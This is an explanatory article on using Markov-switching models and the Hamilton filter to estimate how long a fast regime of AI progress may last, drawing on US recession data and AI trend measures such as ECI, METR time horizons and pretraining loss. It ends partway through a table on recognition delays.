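# Estimating how long a period of fast AI progress will last with Markov-switching models

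## How a Markov-switching model implies the length of a regime

A Markov-switching model is a statistical model of a series, such as quarterly economic output, that moves between a small number of regimes. A regime is a period in which the series grows at one typical rate. The analyst cannot observe the regimes directly and has to infer from the series which one was probably in force at each date. Economists have used these models since the late 1980s, mainly to study recessions.

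If AI has lately been improving faster than it used to, a Markov-switching model can also be used to estimate how long that should be expected to last. The model includes a chance of leaving each regime, which determines how long the regime lasts on average. A trend line through the recent data can't provide this estimate because it has no end point. US recessions come first here because they are the best-studied case.

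### Hamilton's model of US output

In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, the econometrician James Hamilton (1989) proposed that the average growth rate of US output occasionally switches between two values. He fitted the model to postwar real gross national product (GNP) and found one regime with positive average growth and one with negative, which match what people usually call expansions and recessions. A typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of GNP.

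A stripped-down version appears in a later survey by Hamilton (2016), *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*. Growth in quarter t is

y(t) = m(s) + ε(t)

where s is the regime in force, m(s) is the average growth rate in that regime, and ε(t) is random noise from a bell curve centred on zero. For the United States between 1947 and 2004, the official recession dates imply average growth of 4.5% a year in expansions and −1.2% in recessions, with noise that has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. That is a lot of noise. A quarter of 1% growth is unremarkable in either regime, which is why the analyst ends up with a probability for each regime and not a verdict (the calculation behind it, the Hamilton filter, comes later).

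Different forces seem to take over in a recession. Demand falls in many sectors at once, unemployment climbs quickly, and each worsens the other. This is a reason to treat a recession as a separate regime, but one could object that there are no regimes and that a recession is just a run of bad luck. Hamilton takes this objection seriously and notes that anyone who uses a linear model of the economy is committed to it. The same objection will apply to any claim that AI progress has entered a fast regime, since a chance run of strong model releases would look much like one.

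The other half of the model is the rule for switching. Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, define it by the Markov property: the probability of each regime next period depends only on the regime in force now, and not on anything that happened earlier. With two regimes, the whole rule fits in a two-by-two table of transition probabilities. Hamilton's data give these values:

| Regime this quarter | Recession next quarter | Expansion next quarter |
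| --- | --- | --- |
| Recession | 0.755 | 0.245 |
| Expansion | 0.096 | 0.904 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the table really holds two numbers, 0.755 and 0.904. These are the staying probabilities. A staying probability, written p from here on, is the probability that a regime now in force is still in force one period later. (Hamilton's 1989 model also lets the previous four quarters' deviations from average growth carry over into the present one. That affects the estimate of p, but once p is known the carry-over has no bearing on how long a regime lasts.)

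### From the staying probability to the expected duration

Call one unbroken stay in a regime a spell, and let D be its length in periods. A spell lasts exactly one period if the regime ends at the first opportunity, which has probability 1 − p. It lasts exactly two if the regime survives once and then ends, which has probability p(1 − p). In general,

P(D = k) = p^(k−1) × (1 − p)

The length of a regime follows a geometric distribution, as does the number of die rolls needed to get the first six. *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* (2019) explains that this distribution is implicit in the standard model, so a modeller who uses a fixed transition table assumes it without choosing it separately. One odd feature is that the single most likely length is one period, however likely the regime is to continue, because each longer length requires the regime to survive another period.

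The average is easy to get. Every spell lasts at least one period. After that, with probability p, the regime continues, and the spell is then in exactly the position it was in at the start. So the expected duration d must satisfy d = 1 + p × d, which gives

d = 1/(1 − p)

If a regime has probability p of continuing into the next period, its expected duration is 1/(1 − p) periods, which is 10 periods at p = 0.9. *Markov Switching Model for Driver Behavior Prediction* (2021) applies this formula to driving regimes, and *Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH* (2026) applies it to volatility regimes. In the volatility model, daily staying probabilities of 0.978, 0.928 and 0.869 give average durations of about 45 days for calm, 14 for turbulence and 8 for crisis.

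That volatility work also shows why one can't convert p into a duration without knowing the length of the period. A companion model on hourly data also has a calm regime, with a staying probability of 0.906, but its average spell is under 11 hours. "Calm" means something different in the two models, because the hourly one includes lulls too brief to appear in daily data. Anyone who fits such a model to AI progress must also choose a period length, and monthly data may produce a different sort of regime from yearly data.

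How long a regime lasts is different from how far ahead today's regime helps predict later ones. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) calls the first the dwell time and the second the memory length. The quarterly staying probabilities that Hamilton reads off the official US recession dates are 0.95 for expansions and 0.78 for recessions. If the economy is expanding today, the chance that it will be expanding five years from now is about 81%. That is the long-run share of time the model economy spends expanding, so today's regime no longer helps predict the regime that far ahead. The chance that the same expansion lasts all 20 quarters without a break is 0.95^20, or about 36%. How long the present period of fast AI progress will last is a question about dwell time.

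### Exit rates and continuous time

Forecasts about AI usually come in years, and a regime can end on any date, so it helps to have a version of the model without fixed periods. Replace the staying probability with an exit rate λ, the rate per year at which the regime ends. Over a short slice of time, say 1/n of a year, the regime ends with probability of about λ/n. The chance of surviving all n slices is (1 − λ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λ) as the slices shrink. So a yearly staying probability p and an exit rate λ are two ways of writing the same thing:

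p = e^(−λ)

The probability that a spell outlasts t years is e^(−λt), and the expected duration is 1/λ years. In a continuous-time Markov model, the duration must follow this exponential distribution. *Analysis of chronic diseases progression using stochastic modeling* (2021) explains why, using the example of patients who move between stages of an illness. The Markov property requires that time already spent in a state not affect the time remaining, and the exponential is the only continuous distribution that meets this requirement.

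By the same argument, if a regime can end in more than one way, its exit rate is the sum of the separate rates. Suppose a fast period of AI progress could be followed by a slowdown, at a rate of 0.1 per year, or by a still faster period, also at 0.1 per year. Its exit rate is then 0.2 per year and its expected duration is five years, although either exit alone would imply ten.

The discrete and continuous versions give slightly different durations. A quarterly p of 0.95 gives an expected duration of 20 quarters in the discrete version, while the matching exit rate in the continuous version, about 0.205 per year, gives 4.87 years, or 19.5 quarters. The discrete figure is about half a period longer because it counts every spell in whole periods. This difference hardly matters with quarterly data, but it could with yearly data and short regimes.

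### Why most spells are shorter than the average

The median spell length is the value of t at which e^(−λt) equals one half, which is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. A regime with an expected duration of ten years is therefore more likely than not to end within seven. A few very long spells raise the average, and about 63% of spells end before reaching it.

Regime lengths also vary widely. One regime in twenty ends before reaching about 5% of its expected duration, and one in twenty lasts more than three times its expected duration. For a regime expected to last ten years, the 90% range is about six months to thirty years, even for a forecaster who knows the exit rate exactly. Uncertainty about the exit rate widens the range further.

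The lengths of US economic expansions have roughly this shape. *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates US recessions, lists twelve expansions that began and ended between 1945 and 2020. They lasted 64.2 months on average, but seven were shorter than that, and the median was 51.5 months. The shortest lasted 12 months and the longest 128. An exponential distribution with the same average would have a median of about 44 months, which is fairly close for a sample of twelve.

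### Why the age of a regime does not matter

Suppose a regime has already lasted *a* years. The probability that it lasts at least *b* more years is e^(−λ(a+b)) / e^(−λa) = e^(−λb), which does not depend on *a*. Statisticians call this memorylessness. It means that the expected remaining time in a regime is 1/λ, however long the regime has already lasted.

In this model, an expansion's age does not affect its chance of ending in the next quarter. The latest turning point in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* is the trough of April 2020. If no peak has followed (the committee waits many months before it announces one), the expansion was 80 months old by December 2026, already longer than the postwar average. With a quarterly p of 0.95, its expected remaining length was still about five years, the same as in the spring of 2020.

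The model assumes memorylessness rather than estimating it from the data. Lam (1997), in *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence*, dropped this assumption and found that expansions were more likely to end when young. A later section covers models with a changing exit rate. Even if the assumption is right, a regime's age is irrelevant to its expected remaining time only if the forecaster already knows p. When p is uncertain, a long unbroken spell is evidence that p is high, because regimes with a low p seldom last so long. The expected remaining time can then rise with age even though p is constant.

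### What the US data give for p

The transition table above comes from *Markov switching autoregression models*, a worked example from the Python statistics library statsmodels. It refits Hamilton's 1989 model to quarterly GNP growth from 1951 to 1984. Estimated average growth is −0.36% per quarter in recessions and 1.16% in expansions. The staying probabilities of 0.755 and 0.904 give expected durations of 1/0.245, or 4.1 quarters, for recessions and 1/0.096, or 10.4 quarters, for expansions.

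Hamilton's 2016 survey first estimates p from the NBER's dates alone. Of the quarters that the NBER placed in an expansion, 95% were followed by another expansion quarter, so p is 0.95 and the expected duration is 20 quarters. That is nearly twice the earlier estimate and close to the NBER's own average of 64.2 months, or 21.4 quarters. Fitting the simple two-regime model to growth in gross domestic product (GDP) alone gives a p of 0.92.

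| Source of the estimate for expansions | p per quarter | Expected duration (quarters) | Median (quarters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| statsmodels, GNP growth, 1951–84 | 0.904 | 10.4 | 7 |
| Hamilton's survey, GDP growth, 1947–2004 | 0.92 | 12.5 | 9 |
| Hamilton's survey, NBER dates, 1947–2004 | 0.95 | 20 | 14 |

The expected duration depends on 1 − p, the chance of leaving the regime. The three estimates of p are close, but one implies a 0.096 chance of leaving, almost double the 0.05 implied by another. The expected duration becomes more sensitive to p as p approaches 1. Moving p from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about one period, from 0.95 to 0.96 adds five, and from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty. If a regime lasts a long time compared with the interval between observations, an error in p too small to notice can double the estimated duration.

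Part of the gap between 10 and 20 quarters comes from the choice of years. The seven expansions that ended between 1951 and 1984 averaged about 46 months by the NBER's dates, or 15 quarters, and the long expansions of the 1980s and 1990s came afterwards. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the model sorts quarters into regimes. If it classifies one weak patch as a recession, it splits a long expansion into two shorter ones, which lowers the estimate of p.

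Sampling error is large too. For the same 1951–84 data, *mswitch postestimation*, an entry in the Stata manual, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 23.1 quarters for the expected duration of an expansion. The interval is asymmetric because raising p lengthens the duration more than lowering p by the same amount shortens it. The interval is this wide even though the series has 131 observations and several completed spells of each regime.

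Even that interval depends on the model having found the right two regimes. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, refitted the model to revised GNP figures for almost the same years. One solution resembled Hamilton's, with an expansion p of 0.909 and so an expected duration of 11 quarters. Two other solutions fitted the data slightly better. In those, the "recession" regime covered only the occasional quarter of very steep decline, and the expansion p rose to 0.962 or 0.974, giving expected durations of 26 or 39 quarters. The expected duration of "the high-growth regime" in one series therefore ranged from under three years to almost ten, depending on how the solution divided the data into regimes. When Boldin extended the sample by two years, to 1986, the solution that resembled Hamilton's disappeared.

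For AI, the quantity to estimate is p, the probability that the present fast regime, if there is one, will last another year. A p of 0.8 would mean an expected duration of about five years, and a p of 0.95 about twenty. Measurements of how fast AI is improving do not settle which value is closer, because they bear mainly on the growth rate within the regime. We estimate p from the number of times a fast regime has ended, relative to the total time spent in fast regimes. In the postwar United States, for example, twelve economic expansions ended in about 64 years of expansion. For AI, the number of endings depends on which measure of progress one uses and when one thinks its growth rate changed.

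## Choosing a measure of AI progress and counting its regime shifts

Economists who study recessions have an agreed series, quarterly output, and a committee that dates its turning points, but AI researchers have neither. They measure progress by the computing power used in training, test scores, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and how well models predict text. These series sped up or slowed down at different dates, and some kept a steady pace when another changed sharply.

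Nobody seems to have published a Hamilton-style model of AI progress, so the AI calculations from here on illustrate the method by applying it to published trends.

### Training compute changed speed once

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has the longest record of any AI series. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gathers estimates for 123 notable systems going back to the 1950s. Until about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the falling cost of computer chips. From the early 2010s it doubled about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. The paper also describes a group of much larger models that appeared in late 2015, but that was a jump in size and not a faster rate of growth. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that compute for the largest models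 was growing fourfold to fivefold a year, about the same pace.

The compute series therefore has one clear shift, and the regime that followed has not ended. Researchers usually date its start to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The regime is now about 14 years old, or 16 counting from 2010.

The drawback of compute is that it measures what developers put in. Models can start improving faster while compute keeps growing at its old rate, and most people who ask how long fast progress will last want to know what the models can do.

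### Test scores and task lengths sped up in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of model ability. Epoch AI scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

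The evidence for a break is decent but not overwhelming. Epoch compared the two-line fit with a single line on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, and the two-line fit was favoured by about 6 to 1 on the stricter criterion and 13.5 to 1 on the other. When Epoch randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line fit won on the stricter criterion in about 80% of the samples. Formal tests for the number of regimes are harder to pass. The 90% ranges are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Those dates would make a fast regime that was still running in December 2026 between 2.3 and 3.7 years old.

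The slower line is also based on very few models. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those fell between December 2021 and March 2022, when the best score rose from 104 to 119. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no model set a new record for almost a year. The rate of eight points a year is therefore an average over a burst of progress and a near standstill. However, Epoch says its conclusions hold without the pre-2023 models, whose scores are especially uncertain.

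Another widely used measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Epoch found a break in this measure too, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. METR's figures suggest a larger acceleration, of 100% on a logarithmic scale. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, its later estimate for recent models was a doubling about every 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The two comparisons use different start dates for the fast period and different earlier trends, which is enough to explain the gap between 40% and 100%.

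The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR's harder tasks went to stronger human testers, which would bias the doubling time.

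Newer data are scarcer at the top of the range. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The post-2024 pace seems to have held for ECI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov cites an Epoch estimate of 16.6 points a year for the frontier (the best model available at each date).

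### A break, a split or a smooth curve

A series can speed up without having regimes. If the growth rate climbs a little every month, two straight lines will fit better than one, but the break between them will be an artefact of fitting only straight lines. Epoch's ECI analysis did not compare the break with a smooth exponential.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) filled that gap. It covers four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding benchmark. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure.

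| Curve | How the growth rate behaves | Regimes it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global linear | Constant | One |
| Reasoning split | One constant rate for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two, side by side |
| Piecewise linear | Constant, or constant with one change | One or two |
| Log-augmented linear | Rises, but ever more slowly | None |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year | None |
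| Power law | Rises as a power of time | None |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year | None |
| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit as a fixed date approaches | None |

To test how well each curve forecasts, Epoch fitted it to the early part of the data (for ECI, up to June 2024) and measured its errors on all later data. Then it added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months, a horizon Epoch chose in advance. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways and dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

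Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting reasoning models separately from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct results. They started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

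On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on settings like this. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for this benchmark, so it could easily have missed a break.

Five of the eight curves contain no regimes, so if one of them is right, there is no fast regime whose duration could be estimated. A two-regime Markov-switching model would still produce an estimate. If it were fitted to a growth rate that climbs steadily, the model would probably classify the early years as slow and the late years as fast, with one shift and no return. It would produce the same result if there had been a real break in 2024.

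The reasoning split does not quite fit a Markov-switching model either, because it involves a jump in level as well as a change in slope. Hamilton's model switches only the growth rate, so it has to fit a jump as a single period of extremely fast growth. A jump could also explain why the estimated ECI break comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch's data, in September 2024. Epoch's two lines have to meet, so they can only approximate a sudden jump if the steeper line starts before it.

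The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch warns that other kinds of work may not have seen the same gains. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A few months of data can't date a regime shift, but they suggest that a fast regime on benchmarks may correspond to a much smaller speedup in practical work.

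### Whether Anthropic's progress shifted again in 2025

METR staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could still publish its overall conclusions. The main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

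Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI, which since October 2025 has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself.

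The baseline matters for counting regimes because it runs from March 2024 to October 2025, almost exactly the first year and a half of the fast ECI regime. If Anthropic's pace then doubled, one could say that the regime that began in April 2024 gave way to a faster one after about 18 months. (A later section covers whether a speed-up should count as leaving a regime.) The number of completed fast spells since 2024 would then go from zero to one, which would greatly change any estimate of the exit rate.

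The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), thinks this gets the history wrong. The 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate in 2024, but it did by roughly the same amount in late 2025, after which Anthropic took over the frontier. Each laboratory therefore doubled its pace only once, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so later.

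If that is right, Anthropic's baseline period belongs to its slow regime, and no fast spell has ended anywhere. Two would still be unfinished, one a little over two years old at OpenAI and the other about one year old at Anthropic. They should not count as independent evidence, because the same technique would have started both.

This argument looks stronger than the case for a second shift at the frontier. It accounts for METR's lower figure of 1.4 when all developers are included, and it fits an ECI frontier that is still rising at close to its post-2024 rate. It doesn't explain why METR's staff, who saw the redacted evidence, credited mostly AI assistance.

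The size of Anthropic's shift is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that the points fit quite well with a jump in level when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.6 times the old one. Because the error bars are so large, dprkay also says the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match people's expectations.

### The break in pretraining loss

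In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of a different kind. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, and only afterwards teach it to reason or follow instructions. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages:

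loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

where p(i) is the probability given to the correct token at position i and N is the number of tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

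On this series, the fast regime was only ten months old in December 2026, and the years from 2023 to 2025 were slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. On Epoch's ECI, GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4. Mowshowitz also reports concerns that part of the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series and its held-out sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

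*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that the steep stretch is a backlog of research producing results at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this explanation is right, the average of METR's two slopes over the whole period since 2022, somewhere around 0.045 a year, might be a better guide to OpenAI's underlying pace than either slope alone. A constant exit rate would also fit the fast stretch poorly, since the stretch would end when the backlog ran out. gw treats this as the leading explanation but not a settled one, which seems about right.

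If loss is a good measure of ability, ECI should have bent upwards in early 2026 too. Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index did. Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, with many tokens of working, to solve problems, and that getting better at this raises benchmark scores but barely changes loss. They also suggest that OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they gained from each kind of improvement.

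Evidence from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, makes it plausible. Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models and found that ECI rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, about half the overall rate for the best open models. Someone who tracked only pretraining loss would therefore miss about half of the progress in that group. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about his company, that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Techkoll adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that METR's estimate of OpenAI's speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on the fit.

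Loss has two further problems as a series for dating regimes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could change its training objective or how it splits text, which could shift the loss without a matching change in the model's abilities. Loss also has a floor, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows how low that floor is. A fast regime in loss must end as models approach the floor, even if their abilities keep improving.

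### Scales without a natural unit

All of these breaks are changes in slope, and a slope depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A dollar of output means the same thing in any quarter, but an ECI point has no such fixed meaning. The statistical model behind the index can rank AI models and estimate the odds that one will beat another on a test, but it doesn't guarantee that going from 120 to 130 is as large a step in ability as going from 140 to 150.

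Rescaling the ECI can remove the regime shift without changing any model's rank. The index stood at about 128 at the break. Shrinking the part of each score above 128 to 54% of its size lowers the slope after April 2024 from 15.5 points a year to 8.3, which eliminates the shift. Stretching the scale could just as easily create a slowdown.

Measuring time horizons in minutes makes them look safer than they are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are barely easier for AI than those that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

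This probably strengthens the case for a speed-up in 2024. In the METR data that Epoch used, the best horizon was about 5 minutes in March 2023 and about 30 minutes in October 2024, so the frontier crossed the easy stretch before the break. If ability had improved steadily, the horizon should have grown faster during those months than afterwards, but it grew more slowly.

ECI and time horizons both changed slope in 2024, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both measures depend on tasks that a computer can grade, and developers train their models on such tasks, so the two series could share the same distortion. Training compute has a natural unit, but it measures an input. Someone who wants to estimate how long fast progress will last first has to decide what kind of progress matters to them.

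### Why a record of best scores fits the model badly

In the simple version of Hamilton's model, growth in each period is scattered around the regime's average in a bell curve. But ECI's frontier is a running maximum, so it stays flat until an AI model beats the record, and it can never fall. Only 14 of the 49 months from December 2021 to December 2025 brought a new record, and growth was exactly zero in the other 35.

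A two-regime model fitted to those monthly figures would most likely sort months into those with a record and those without. Its staying probabilities would then describe the release schedules of a few companies. Boldin's alternative solutions for US output had a similar problem, with a "recession" regime that covered only the occasional very bad quarter.

Release dates can also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. If companies ship models more often, improvements that would have waited for one big release appear in several small ones, and an analysis that weights every release equally gives busy periods more influence. One version of Epoch's April 2026 test guards against this by drawing straight lines between records and reading off a value for every day. This works well for comparing curves but would be a mistake for a Markov-switching model, because each day between two records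 would show the same growth as the day before, and the fitted model would imply that regimes hardly ever end. The method also uses the next record before anyone knew it, so it can't be used to recognise a shift as it happens.

The scores also have measurement error. Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from about 115 to 133, and those 18 points are more than a year of growth even in the fast regime. A running maximum makes the error worse, because a model whose score is too high by luck is more likely to set a record, which then stands until another model beats it.

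Averaging all the leading models over each half-year would avoid most of these problems, but it would leave only eight observations in four years. Even with 131 quarters of data, Hamilton's estimate of the expected duration of an expansion was very uncertain. It seems more sensible to take the dates of the shifts from published work and infer duration from them.

### AI winters and the three histories

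No modern series contains an undisputed end to a fast regime. People usually look for one in the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after a boom. By convention, the first boom ran from 1956 to 1974 and the second from 1980 to 1987.

These dates fit the historical record reasonably well, but they are less exact than they look. The first boom began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name, and it ended in stages. The US government cut support for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. James Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), written for Britain's Science Research Council, led to deep cuts in Britain. Daniel Crevier's history *AI: The Tumultuous Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993) describes how the Pentagon's research agency also reduced its support, and by 1974 money for AI projects was hard to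 find in the United States. The boom therefore lasted between 10 and 18 years, depending on which event marks its end. The second boom was built on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. A well-known one went into use at the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1980, and the market for the specialised computers that ran such programs collapsed in 1987.

Historians date these booms by funding and sentiment. The two booms and two winters don't appear in the compute series, because training compute doubled about every 20 months throughout. Counting the winters as exits therefore requires two strong assumptions. The first is that the present era could end the same way, through a loss of confidence and funding. The second is that a boom in 1960s research grants is comparable to one built on products with over a billion users. But leaving the winters out means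 estimating the exit rate from data that contain no exits.

The evidence supports three ways of counting regime shifts. The single-era history is based on the compute series. The recurring-boom history adds the two earlier booms. The recent-speed-up history is based on ECI and nostalgebraist's view of Anthropic, so it has no exit yet; the opposing view would add one completed spell of about 18 months. This history leaves out the slower regime that ended in April 2024, because the end of a slow regime is evidence about a fast regime's exit rate only if both regimes have the same exit rate.

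| History | Fast regime begins | Completed spells | Years observed in the fast regime | What counts as an exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-era | About 2012 | 0 | About 14 | A lasting fall in the growth of training compute, back towards its pre-2010 rate |
| Recurring-boom | 1956, 1980 and about 2012 | 2 (18 and 7 years) | About 39 | An AI winter, with a broad collapse in funding and interest |
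| Recent-speed-up | April 2024 | 0 | About 2.7 | A lasting move of the ECI trend away from about 15 points a year |

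## Fitting the model and recognising a regime shift in time

The dates in these three histories all come from hindsight. In real time, a forecaster has only a few noisy readings to judge whether a fast regime has begun or ended. The usual tool is the Hamilton filter, which starts with a probability for each regime and updates it with each new observation. The same calculation gives the likelihood, which analysts use to estimate the growth rates and staying probabilities.

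### How the Hamilton filter works

The regime may have changed since the last observation, so the analyst begins by predicting which one is in force now. The fast regime could have continued from the last period, or the slow regime could have just ended:

predicted P(fast) = p(fast) × P(fast last period) + (1 − p(slow)) × P(slow last period)

The analyst then works out how well each regime explains the new growth figure, y. If growth in a regime is scattered around an average m in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the density of y under that regime is

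f(y | regime) = exp(−(y − m)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Bayes' rule combines the prediction with these densities:

P(fast | y) = predicted P(fast) × f(y | fast) / f(y)

where f(y) = predicted P(fast) × f(y | fast) + predicted P(slow) × f(y | slow). The result is the filtered probability of the fast regime, and it becomes the starting point for the next period.

The denominator f(y) is the whole model's density for the new figure, calculated from earlier data alone. Hamilton shows that multiplying these densities over all periods gives the likelihood of the series, so one pass through the data produces both the regime probabilities and a measure of how well the model fits.

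### A worked example with ECI growth

Suppose that growth in the ECI over each half-year, expressed as an annual rate, averages 8 points in the slow regime and 15 in the fast one, close to the slopes before and after April 2024. For illustration, the noise has a standard deviation of 6 points and both regimes have a staying probability of 0.95 per half-year, which implies an expected duration of ten years. The forecaster initially gives the fast regime a probability of 0.05.

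Growth over the next three half-years turns out to be 14, 16 and 9. Before the first figure arrives, the predicted probability of the fast regime is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Leaving out the constant 1/(σ√(2π)), which cancels, the density of 14 is e^(−1/72) = 0.986 in the fast regime and e^(−36/72) = 0.607 in the slow one. The filtered probability is therefore

0.095 × 0.986 / (0.095 × 0.986 + 0.905 × 0.607) = 0.146

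Repeating the calculation for the other two figures gives the rest of this table. The last column is explained further on.

| Half-year | Growth | Predicted P(fast) | Filtered P(fast) | Smoothed P(fast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.362 | 0.259 | 0.259 |

A growth reading of 14 is one point from the fast regime's average and six from the slow regime's, yet it raises the probability of the fast regime to only 15%. Growth is noisy enough that the slow regime would produce a reading of 14 or more in about one half-year in six, and a reading of exactly 14 is only 1.6 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one. A reading of 11.5, halfway between the two averages, is equally likely in both regimes, and each point above it multiplies the odds of the fast regime by about 1.21. The first reading would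 have had to be about 23 to raise the probability above 50% on its own.

### How long recognition takes

Now suppose that the fast regime has begun and that every reading is exactly 15. Each reading roughly doubles the odds, but the prediction step allows for a change of regime between readings, which pulls the probability back towards one half. The filtered probability rises from 5% to 17%, 34%, 52%, 68%, 79%, 87% and 91%. It passes 50% after a year and a half and 90% after three and a half years. A forecaster who used these settings and saw these readings from April 2024 onwards would have been 79% sure of the fast regime by October 2026.

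The delay depends heavily on the settings:

| Settings | Half-years to pass 50% | Half-years to pass 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the example | 3 | 7 |
| Starting probability of 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
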